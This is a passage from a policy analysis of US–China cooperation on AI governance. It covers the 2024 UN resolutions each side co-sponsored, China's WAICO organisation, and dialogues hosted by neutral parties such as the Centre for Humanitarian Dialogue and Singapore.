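Congress acted on the first worry in 2011, when it barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China. The science office still took part in a dialogue with Chinese officials that May. In September the Justice Department defended the office, arguing that Congress can't use its budget powers to stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy. Congress's auditors disagreed, and found in October that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the dialogue. The ban on NASA remains, but NASA reads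 it as allowing multilateral meetings. Its scientists can therefore join Chinese colleagues at a conference run by a third party, but can't easily organise one with them. At least for NASA, American law restricts joint ownership more than neutral hosting.

The same distrust has narrowed other shared arrangements. In June 2023 House Republicans led by Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, urged the State Department to let the US–China agreement on science and technology lapse. Gallagher dismissed that year's wider revival of official talks as "zombie engagement". The department renewed the agreement in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. In September 2024 the same committee published a report attacking a Shenzhen institute that Tsinghua and the University of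 California, Berkeley, owned together, arguing that such partnerships help China's military. Berkeley said it would give up its share. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to stop Americans from doing AI research with Chinese companies.

These critics were mostly talking about research, and a discussion of risk gives away much less. Defining "weapon", for example, doesn't help anyone build one. But the November agenda was more sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen contains some knowledge of how to design one, and each government could learn from detailed results what the other's models can do. American officials who wanted to reassure Congress might discuss only general principles, and their Chinese counterparts could then reasonably question the purpose of the exchange.

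Former American officials have answered the second worry, that talks only buy time, by pointing to the Cold War. Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of State, and Graham Allison, a former assistant secretary of defense, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023 that Washington and Moscow learned to limit nuclear dangers while still enemies, and that the United States and China should begin on AI before they trusted each other. On this view, dialogue is a way of managing competition and doesn't require goodwill. Kahl's participation in the Brookings team supports a similar point, because he spent two years at the Pentagon preparing for a possible war with China and still thought the meetings worth attending. By the reasoning about biased advisers, his approval should count for more with American hawks than that of a scholar who has always favoured engagement.

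Brookings adds that the US government would have to work in parallel with allies and partners on a shared set of principles for managing the risks of military AI, and so wouldn't depend on China's good faith. This is a sensible answer to a senator who worries about trusting China. But readers in Beijing, a few months before the next list of export controls, could take it as a description of the exclusive circles that Mao complained about. Each co-convener has to defend the dialogue at home, and the most effective arguments for doing so are liable to weaken support for it in the other country.

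## What did the exchange of support for two UN resolutions in 2024 achieve?

In 2024 the United States and China tried reciprocal co-sponsorship, in which each of two states adds its name to a UN draft resolution that the other has introduced. China co-sponsored a US resolution on AI in the General Assembly in March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July. This was a kind of joint ownership that didn't require them to write anything together. The Geneva talks, which fell between the two resolutions, ended without any common text.

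### How a draft gets its sponsors

Any of the UN's 193 member states can propose a resolution to the General Assembly. The lead country usually writes the first draft, circulates it, and holds informal consultations where other delegations ask for changes. It decides which changes to accept, depending on how many sponsors and votes it wants. It then submits the draft to the UN's staff, who issue it as a numbered document with the first sponsors' names at the top. Other countries can join as sponsors until the Assembly acts on the draft. If nobody asks for a vote, the Assembly adopts the resolution by consensus.

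A country that co-sponsors a UN resolution late shares the credit for a text that another country wrote. It may have influenced the wording, because a lead country that badly wants a particular sponsor will make concessions to get it, but it has no veto. If China had refused to sponsor the American draft, the United States could have gone ahead and probably won a vote, losing only the appearance of unanimity. A Chinese co-convener of a scientific dialogue has more power than a late sponsor.

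General Assembly resolutions are also not legally binding (Axios' *Scoop*, 2024), so a government can sponsor one without changing what it does.

### Who signed which draft

According to Axios, US Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield had sought Beijing's support since December 2023, and the United States accepted comments and small changes from 120 countries. Developing countries asked for language on the threat to jobs and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access.

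The draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), dated 11 March, lists 55 countries on its first page, but not China. The United Nations record of the 21 March meeting, at which the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, lists China among the additional sponsors. China therefore joined after the United States had submitted the text, in the ten days before its adoption. Together, the two lists contain 123 different countries.

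China submitted its draft on 25 June. The 28 initial sponsors included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela but no Western government. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July, again without a vote, as *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). "Capacity-building" is the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to do something themselves.

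The United States co-sponsored China's resolution. The UN General Assembly's list of sponsors includes it among 115 countries that joined after China submitted the draft, bringing the total to 143. Press accounts were vague about the American role. The Associated Press wrote of American "support", both in ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* and in the version by Lederer (2024), *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. "Support" could mean only that the United States didn't object.

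Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) says that over 140 countries said yes, but there was no vote, and the figure is the number of sponsors.

Signing both drafts was common. By a count from the two lists, 104 countries did so, but only four of them (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) were first sponsors of both.

Some countries sponsored only one of the two resolutions. Russia sponsored only the Chinese draft. India and the Philippines, which have territorial disputes with China, sponsored only the American draft, as did Guatemala, Haiti, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Paraguay, which all recognised Taiwan. Other absences had no obvious political reason, but a rival could evidently decline to sponsor a draft without causing a scandal. The United States and China each chose to sponsor the other's draft, which suggests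 that they were willing to be seen cooperating but does not show how much they agreed.

### What each side wrote and what it accepted

The American and Chinese texts share a good deal of language. Both begin their list of decisions by resolving "to bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries", and the Chinese text adds cooperation on capacity-building. They differ mainly in how they treat risk, rights and trade.

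| Subject | American resolution, March | Chinese resolution, July |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Trustworthy AI that helps meet the UN's development goals | AI capacity in developing countries |
| Human rights | A call to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | A statement that human rights must be respected |
| Privacy | Part of the definition of trustworthy AI, and the subject of separate clauses | No mention |
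| Safety measures | Testing before deployment, risk monitoring, reporting of incidents | No equivalent list |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms |
| Business environment | A need for collaboration to make it non-discriminatory | A direct call to make it non-discriminatory |
| Military AI | Outside the definition | Excluded in so many words |

The United States got its vocabulary into the Chinese resolution. China's text reaffirms the March resolution and uses "safe, secure and trustworthy" four more times. It also repeats most of the American definition of that phrase, including that AI systems should be reliable, explainable, ethical and respectful of human rights. But the repeated passage ends just before the words "privacy preserving", and the Chinese text doesn't mention privacy anywhere else. The omission is convenient for a government with extensive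 surveillance powers, though the Chinese drafters may have been shortening a long sentence.

China had already accepted the privacy language in March, along with the call to stop using systems that violate human rights. This carried little risk because the Assembly named no such systems and gave nobody the job of identifying them. The American text also refers to countries' "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches", which would let Beijing say it applies the principles in its own way.

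The United States accepted more of China's political language in July. Under the resolution, member states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in developing and using AI, though they should also respect intellectual property. The resolution also expresses concern that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder the development of AI. It names no country, but China regularly calls American sanctions and trade restrictions unlawful, so its diplomats very likely had them in mind.

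China didn't get everything it usually asks for. Its spokespeople want the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but the resolution supports a central role for the UN only in "international development cooperation", a narrower role that few governments would dispute. China also settled for less on technology transfer. It accepted the phrase "mutually agreed terms" in its own text, which lets the technology's owner refuse to hand it over.

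### Does "non-discriminatory" mean no export controls?

The clause on business is the most relevant to the suspicion of containment. In the American resolution, it appears midway through a long paragraph that begins with the duties of companies and ends with competition policy. There, the Assembly recognises a need for more collaboration, including between governments and businesses, to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". In the Chinese resolution, the phrase appears in its own paragraph, where the Assembly calls on the international community to provide such an environment.

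The United States had therefore introduced the phrase before China became a sponsor. The UN documents don't show who asked for it. But once it was in an American text, American diplomats would have found it awkward to refuse a firmer version in a Chinese one.

A Chinese official could reasonably apply the clause to chips, because a rule that lets a firm in one country buy a processor but stops a firm in China from buying the same one is discrimination in the everyday sense. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) highlighted the clause, which is useful to quote in future arguments about export controls.

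An American official could read the same words and see no conflict with US chip controls. The United States defends those controls chiefly as a way to keep advanced computing from China's military, and neither resolution covers military AI. The clause also covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, which by definition respect human rights, so a company that supplies surveillance technology to the police would arguably fall outside it. The text is also not binding.

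Leaving out military uses made both resolutions easier to agree on, since neither government wants the General Assembly to discuss its weapons. But it also left out the main reason Washington gives for the controls. The two governments could then endorse a sentence about fair treatment without discussing what they disagree about, which is whether the military argument is sound.

The Chinese delegation had complained directly about American restrictions in Geneva. A version of that complaint was later included in a UN resolution that the United States supported in New York, but only after all references to the United States, chips and export controls were removed.

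### "Complementary", or a victory for each side

After the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role and called the two texts complementary, according to ABC News. But a spokesperson for the American mission said negotiators had shaped the Chinese text to further the vision and approach the United States had set out in March.

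Both descriptions are partly right. The Chinese resolution's repeated phrases and its reaffirmation of the March resolution support the American claim. But the American text included many demands that developing countries had made for years and that China likes to champion, such as help with infrastructure and training. So even if the Chinese resolution furthered an American approach, the United States had already adjusted that approach to win votes in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

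The press on each side gave the credit to its own government. Axios called China's co-sponsorship a "rare diplomatic victory" for the United States, while Xinhua's headline described China as leading global cooperation on AI. This helps the design work, because each government can present the exchange at home as a win. But it also means that Chinese readers may barely notice US support for China's resolution, which would then do little to change their minds about American motives.

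They were more likely to notice the US Treasury's proposed rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The Treasury had proposed it on 21 June, four days before China submitted its draft. Fu attacked the rule in the same remarks in which he thanked the United States. Global Times' *UN adopts Chinese resolution on closing AI gap* (2024) carried a demand directly under its headline that Washington reverse the rule. The Treasury issued its final rule that October.

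The official from the earlier examples starts with a 60% belief that Washington wants to contain China. Suppose she thinks there was a 90% chance that Washington would sponsor the Chinese text if it didn't want containment, and a 70% chance if it did, because signing committed it to little. The signature then lowers her belief to 54%. Now suppose she thinks a rule like the Treasury's has a 90% chance if Washington wants containment and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Her belief rises to 68%, only 5 percentage points lower than if the United States had never signed. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but any realistic set would give a similar result, because a non-binding signature that most of the world also gave can't outweigh a rule that costs Chinese companies money.

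### Two subjects with two owners

The exchange did give China a leading role, which it often lacks in discussions of AI risk. China chose a subject, wrote the first draft, ran the negotiations and won US support. Xinhua reported four rounds of consultations with member states. This answers the complaint that the West picks the topics better than inviting China to a meeting whose programme is already set.

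But each government led on the subject it already preferred, the United States on trustworthy systems and China on access for developing countries. Neither had to draft anything on the other's subject, decide which mattered more, or give up something to get both into a single plan. Brookings and Tsinghua also write separate glossaries, although they at least define the same words.

The texts overlap mostly on development, where the two governments compete for approval more than they disagree, because both want to be seen helping poorer countries. A Chinese official who thinks AI safety is a pretext would learn little from American support for training courses in Zambia.

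Catastrophic risk is almost absent from both resolutions. The closest passages are one on accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors" in the American preamble, and a reference to "potential risks and challenges" in the Chinese resolution. Neither resolution mentions loss of control or AI that could help someone build a biological weapon. Four months before the American resolution, both governments had accepted stronger language on misuse and control in the Bletchley Declaration, which came from a summit convened by Britain. The forum explains part of the difference, because a General Assembly text needs the support of many countries that have no advanced AI industry and are more worried about electricity. Still, the example gives little reason to expect that reciprocal co-sponsorship would work on the subjects where suspicion of containment is strongest.

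The American resolution encourages testing AI systems before deployment and reporting vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents. China endorsed these measures more than two years before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed discussing tests and an incident channel with Beijing. A Chinese negotiator accused at home of accepting an American idea could point out that China had already sponsored it at the UN, together with India, Pakistan and Nigeria. This is a modest use for the resolution, but it may be the most practical one. The clauses are so general, though, that a negotiator would still have to work out what counts as an incident.

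Swapping the subjects would test the design harder. If China introduced a resolution on loss of control and the United States signed it, the text would be hard to dismiss as an American attempt to slow China down. If the United States introduced one on access to computing power and China signed it, American officials would have had to decide what access they were prepared to give. Each government would be writing about the subject on which the other doubts its sincerity, which would make its draft much better evidence of what it wanted but also makes it unlikely to volunteer.

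### From an exchange to an organisation in Shanghai

Neither resolution commits the two governments to exchange support again, and a single exchange doesn't establish a practice. The only dedicated follow-up in the Chinese text is a request for the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face. China and Zambia also hosted a high-level meeting on the resolution's subject, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. Zambia was a natural partner because it was a first sponsor of both drafts, but the choice also kept China and the developing world in charge of the subject.

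American policy changed too. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He was objecting to global governance in general, not to any Chinese draft, and the 2024 resolutions imposed no controls. But an official who holds that view has less reason to spend months gathering sponsors for a UN resolution or to co-sponsor another country's.

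China's most ambitious project since then is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026). China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation on AI and to keep the technology "beneficial, safe and fair".

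WAICO's founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states, according to Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). The United States is not a founding member. The news reports name eleven founders, counting China, and all eleven sponsored the Chinese resolution of 2024. Six of them, including Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, also sponsored the American one, so at least some of WAICO's founders are willing to work with Washington.

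China's resolution had 143 sponsors, but its founding agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organization had only 29 signatories, about a fifth as many. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty. Governments take longer to join an organisation than to support a text that requires nothing of them, so more may join later. Even so, the drop gives a rough idea of how much of the 2024 support depended on the resolution requiring nothing.

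WAICO formally belongs to its 29 members, but China appears to have the leading role. China proposed the organization and provides its headquarters, and the Chinese foreign minister signed first, according to official accounts. Xi called it "a major move by China" to answer the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The other members' influence will depend on who funds WAICO, who runs the secretariat and how the members vote. Chinese participants have reason to ask the same questions about IDAIS.

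UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. His presence gave the organisation some international standing, but didn't make it part of the UN, whose General Assembly has its own scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI. Guterres also said at the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI, and that every nation needs a seat at the table. This fairly describes China's case against a dialogue between two powers, though it could equally be an objection to an organisation that doesn't include the United States, whose companies build many of the strongest models.

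At the conference, Xi combined two subjects that Chinese officials often raise separately. He called for human control of AI and opposed stretching the idea of national security in the field, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. WAICO might therefore come to discuss the dangers of advanced AI alongside access to technology and objections to American controls.

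No Chinese official would suspect WAICO of being a Western plan to hold China back, because it leaves the West out. But an organisation that China leads can't give Beijing new evidence about what Americans want. American officials are also likely to treat a safety proposal from Shanghai much as the *Global Times* treated Amodei's. A Chinese scientist who took a concern about losing control of AI to WAICO wouldn't have to explain at home who wrote the agenda, but would probably have to go elsewhere to get a commitment from the American companies that build it.

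## What have third-party hosts obtained from Chinese participants?

In July and October 2023, staff from three Western companies that build large AI models met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Shaikh Group, a private mediator specialising in conflicts such as those in the Middle East, convened the meetings, which stayed secret until the *Financial Times* reported them in January 2024. Since then, other mediators, the government of Singapore, several American allies and the UN have hosted Chinese participants for talks on AI. These talks show what Chinese participants will agree to when neither China nor the United States calls the meeting.

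### A private channel in Geneva

The other press accounts of the Shaikh Group's meetings all draw on the *Financial Times* report, which relied partly on unnamed participants. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy experts, and the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Google DeepMind knew about the talks but did not join them, according to DailyAI.

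No Chinese company attended, so if OpenAI had offered to test its models in a certain way, none could have offered the same. Yet Chinese companies were willing to discuss AI risk with foreigners. Only five months after the second Geneva meeting, senior figures from Zhipu AI and ByteDance signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing. They may have preferred a meeting at home with a Chinese partner, or the subject may have become more important to them by then.

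The Shaikh Group seems to have set the agenda. Its head, Salman Shaikh, said the group wanted to draw attention to risks and opportunities that countries share (Cohen, 2024, *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*). Participants talked about investment in safety research and about policy proposals connected with the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI and the Bletchley summit. The press accounts don't indicate whether the Chinese participants could refuse a topic.

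The organisers briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand, so Beijing could have kept Tsinghua away but didn't. After the meeting became public, the Chinese embassy in London said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance and develop standards "based on broad consensus". Beijing evidently found a private Western mediator acceptable. This required less trust than believing the mediator's account of American motives would, because attending a secret meeting committed China to nothing.

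The meetings produced no public text, and DailyAI noted that little was known about the results of the first two. The organisers planned more talks, on how to align AI systems with laws and social norms.

### What a Swiss mediator got from Chinese experts

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a Swiss foundation that mediates in armed conflicts, has published more about its work. It spent two years consulting Chinese, American, European and Latin American experts on a draft code of conduct for military AI systems. The participants were academics and former officials who knew about the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design or law. HD wanted them to set aside their governments' public positions and see whether they could agree on limits before such systems became too common to restrict.

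According to the *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems* from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), the experts agreed only that considering restrictions like those in the draft could make the systems safer. They did not accept the restrictions themselves. The draft belongs to HD, so a Chinese participant could help write it without having to defend it in Beijing.

On 24 October 2023, two HD staff members proposed a dialogue on military AI to the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the Tsinghua centre already working with Brookings, according to the centre's *CISS and HD Hold a Dialogue on “Artificial Intelligence Security Governance”* (2023). CISS agreed, and the two co-hosted four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025.

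According to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts worked through scenarios that included an AI system for advising naval commanders mistaking a civilian ship for a military one. They discussed how poor training data could cause the mistake, how automated decision-making could make it worse, and how the lack of an agreed way for agencies in different countries to communicate could turn it into a crisis. In another scenario, an AI-enabled weapon on land does something nobody intended, and the experts had to decide how far its designers, operators and overseers were responsible.

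They recommended starting with technical problems such as bias and unreliability, then exchanging information about faults and major security risks. They also wanted to slow AI-assisted decisions at critical moments so that people have time to think. Defence and foreign policy institutions would be invited as observers. These proposals are much more specific than anything known from the Shaikh Group's meetings. CISS does commissioned research for the Chinese Foreign Ministry and other ministries, so its experts have a way to put the proposals to officials.

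But HD was no longer a neutral host in the strict sense, since a Chinese institution co-owned the series, and the non-Chinese participants were Europeans. The published summary doesn't mention export controls, which Chinese critics often raise with Americans. The Chinese experts may have had less reason to argue about them with people whose governments didn't lead the policy.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) has brought Chinese and American experts together on narrower subjects. In 2024 they discussed how unmanned naval vessels might accidentally cause a crisis, according to *HD’s impact in 2024* (2025). HD came closest to government action in cybersecurity, where it arranged talks between China and India that led to a joint study group. The group's recommendations were "under higher level review", according to HD's report on 2025, *Mitigating War, Pursuing Peace* (2026).

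Another Swiss body, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, held a US–China expert meeting on AI and nuclear energy in Vienna in December 2025. The centre's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) is a chair's summary, which a chair can usually issue without every participant's agreement. This makes it easy to publish, but nobody can cite it as a text that the Chinese participants approved. The Geneva centre's partners were an American research centre and a Viennese one, with no Chinese institution among them.

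### Singapore's two meetings

Singapore has got Chinese experts to put their names to far more technical detail than the private mediators have. In April 2025 it gathered AI researchers from many countries for an International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. This document lists the research its contributors thought most important, covering how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones, and control them once they are in use. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were among the lead authors, so Singapore shared the drafting with Chinese experts from the start.

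The second exchange, on 18–19 May 2026, had more than 100 participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a section on how society can prepare for AI failures and misuse that developers don't prevent. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. For example, an agent should have no more access than its task requires, and people should be able to interrupt it.

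The 2026 edition lists the people who did each job, which shows how much of the work Singapore kept. The table counts these people by the location of their institution.

| Job | Singapore | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Writing coordinators | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Secretariat | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, supplied most of the secretariat. Concordia AI supplied two other secretariat members and one of the three lead writers. Chinese involvement in this supporting work is more visible than it has been at IDAIS, even though IDAIS has Chinese conveners and Singapore's exchange doesn't.

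The steering committee includes all four original IDAIS conveners, so Singapore drew on people who already trusted each other, and they deserve part of the credit for its success. Someone in Beijing who thinks Yao and Zhang are too close to Western scientists has the same reason to doubt both IDAIS and the Singapore project.

Chinese companies were absent from Geneva in 2023 but took part in Singapore. The 2026 list of contributors includes employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, along with people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, so its presence beside American companies is an achievement for the host. People from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, also took part. All of them contributed as individuals, so the report does not bind any company or government.

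Officials from Britain, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea also contributed, but nobody from the US government is listed. Singapore attracted Chinese experts with links to the state and American experts with links to companies, but they were not the officials who would have to agree to anything binding.

### How the Singapore text avoids an argument

The Singapore Consensus is an agreement about what to study. Casper and Mindermann exclude AI policy research from its scope and describe the text as a scientific consensus on technical research, "not a policy document". The contributors didn't have to settle who may buy advanced chips, whether to slow AI development, or which country should inspect another's laboratories.

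The choice of topics reduces conflict further. The text emphasizes "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that competitors can share without losing much. Its model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety standards. A better way to test whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability would help a Chinese company and an American one about equally.

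In London, the IDAIS scientists asked developers to delay releasing open-weight models, which would be costly for Chinese companies. The Singapore contributors, who met a month later, instead called for research on how to test these models for the worst misuse before release, filter their training data, and remove dangerous knowledge so that nobody can easily train it back in. A Chinese developer could support all this research without promising to delay or withhold any models.

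The 2026 text describes the problem more bluntly than the remedies. It puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and links them to many cases of misuse. It also warns that some developers are about to release models with worrying biological capabilities and no effective safeguards. It names no country, but readers would know that Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models. Chinese contributors still put their names to the report, perhaps because it left the decision about release to others.

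The drafting process also favoured agreement. The writers started from the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, and other recent lists of research priorities. They sent a draft to the steering committee and all participants, then revised it over several rounds of comments to keep the points that most people accepted. The Chinese members therefore had repeated chances to object, but the starting material came largely from the international AI safety community, so it is hard to tell how much of the agenda they chose.

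Some of the agreement probably existed before Singapore invited participants. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages. It found at least moderate overlap on every major risk category it tracked except privacy, and strong overlap on the need for users to know how AI systems work. The comparison relied on researchers' judgement, with no formal measure of how often coders agreed, and the documents date from before Trump's second term. Still, the results suggest that a host who sticks to technical risks is asking Chinese experts to agree with positions already found in Chinese documents.

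Casper and Mindermann acknowledge a drawback of leaving out policy. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Singapore obtained Chinese agreement on research, but much of the danger comes from companies not applying what researchers already know. Getting them to apply it would require rules and incentives, which the text leaves out.

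### When American allies host

Governments have hosted larger and more politically important meetings. Since 2023 there have been two series of international summits, one on AI in general and one on its military uses. Most of the hosts have been US allies. They still count as neutral hosts, but Chinese officials have good reason to question whether they are impartial.

The two powers' records on the main text of each summit are as follows.

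| Summit | Host | China endorsed | United States endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military AI, February 2023 | Netherlands | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | No | Yes |
| Seoul, military AI, September 2024 | South Korea | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, military AI, February 2026 | Spain | No | No |
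| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Yes | Yes |

China endorsed four of the seven texts and the United States five. Both endorsed the texts from The Hague, Bletchley and New Delhi.

Hosts have obtained company commitments and policy statements from Chinese participants even when the Chinese government didn't endorse the summit's text. China did not join the intergovernmental statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but Zhipu AI joined the safety commitments that companies made there, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. Fewer than half of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the text. China did not, but its delegation said it would keep bringing AI into its armed forces, avoid an arms race and be open about its policy, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

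### Did the host, the content or the moment decide?

A host's alliance with Washington doesn't explain which texts China refused. American allies hosted the meetings that produced all the texts except New Delhi's, and China endorsed three of those six. It signed at Bletchley, which Britain hosted, but not at the Seoul summit that Britain co-hosted six months later. The evidence that the host matters is somewhat stronger for South Korea, a neighbour with American troops on its soil, where China refused both texts. But China also refused the text in Spain, which doesn't matter to Chinese security planning in the same way.

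The state of US–China relations explains China's record no better. China endorsed the text of the summit in The Hague, which took place less than two weeks after American forces shot down the Chinese balloon, but refused to endorse the text of the Seoul summit in May 2024, a week after the official AI talks in Geneva. Timing explains the American record much more easily, since the Biden administration endorsed all four texts from its time in office, while the Trump administration has endorsed only one of three.

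Of the possible explanations for when China signs, the content of the texts fits its record best. The texts from The Hague and Bletchley mostly expressed concern and promised more discussion, and those from Paris and New Delhi dwelt on spreading AI's benefits, which China also promotes. Governments went further in Seoul, where in May 2024 they agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe, and where that September the military summit replaced a call to action with a "blueprint". China seems to sign texts that are general or deal with access, and to hold back when a text comes closer to restricting what countries build.

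Seven cases are too few to settle the question, especially since anyone sorting the texts into general and specific already knows which ones China signed. The UN resolution of March 2024 is also a partial counterexample, because it encouraged testing before deployment and incident reporting, and China co-sponsored it two months before refusing the Seoul text. China may have accepted those measures because of the UN setting or because the wording was loose enough.

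This pattern suggests that an organiser's choice of a host in Bern instead of London would matter less than the choice of what to put in the text. It also means that a Chinese signature on a general declaration is poor evidence that the host has overcome any suspicion.

### The UN as host

The UN is the third party China most often says it wants. In July 2026 the UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, co-chaired by ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months of consultations. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

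The programme had separate sessions on the gap in access to AI and on safe and trustworthy systems, which is closer to China's preferred agenda than most Western meetings come. But the United States sent only working-level officials, and one of them, a White House adviser, talked mainly about adoption, growth and liberty. Moving the agenda towards what China wants may have made the meeting less useful for discussing catastrophic risk with Americans.

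CAICT offered something more practical at a neighbouring UN event, the AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency held in Geneva the same week. It launched an initiative asking organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. Western governments also want cooperation on testing, and CAICT was able to take the lead without answering an American proposal or waiting for an American partner. It is unclear whether foreign laboratories will share anything with a think tank tied to the Chinese state.

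### What a third party can offer

HD, Singapore and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, all neutral hosts, brought Chinese and Western experts together during the gap between the official AI talks of May 2024 and those of September 2026. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was still calling for the official talks to resume, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

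IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue did so too, however, and neither has a neutral convener. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, by the Tsinghua scholars Xiao and Zhu, credits unofficial dialogues in general with keeping channels open when diplomacy isn't going well. Edelman, a former American official, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that experts can explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". That applies to any Track 2 meeting, whether or not the host is neutral.

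A third party does have some advantages. It can carry ideas between two sides that don't want to be seen meeting, as HD did on nuclear risks before the US–China summits of 2026. It can also invite people whom a Chinese or American body would find awkward to approach. In 2024 HD held a workshop for Chinese experts and mostly Republican Americans on how the two countries might cooperate if Trump returned to office. It could have looked like interference if Tsinghua had invited one American party's experts in an election year, and if Brookings had been the host, Chinese participants might have wondered whether it could speak for people close to Trump.

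An invitation from Singapore gives both sides the same status, so neither looks weak for accepting it. Critics in Beijing can say that Washington set the terms when China accepts an American invitation, and Congress may question why Americans are attending a Chinese conference. The effect of a Singaporean invitation may be largest early in a dialogue, when nobody knows whether a meeting is worth defending.

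Discretion protects participants in a similar way, but only while the meetings stay secret. Cohen's report on the Shaikh Group's meetings, in a partisan American outlet, described them as covert and Tsinghua as "CCP-backed". An open conference would have attracted less such attention. Secrecy also makes a neutral host's record difficult to judge. HD states that much of its most important work in 2025 was not public. It would be unreasonable to expect a mediator to publish everything, but Chinese officials who weren't at a meeting can't be reassured by an agenda they haven't seen.

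### Who would answer for it in Beijing?

A sceptic in China could point to Western connections at most of these hosts. HD runs its main annual forum with the Norwegian government, and in 2024 it worked with the US State Department's counterterrorism bureau on a meeting about detainees in Syria. Singapore's 2026 secretariat included someone from the Future of Life Institute, a US-based campaign group on AI risk. Its steering committee had a member from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of mostly American AI companies. None of this shows that the hosts favoured the United States, but critics who see safety proposals as attempts to contain China will suspect bias without proof.

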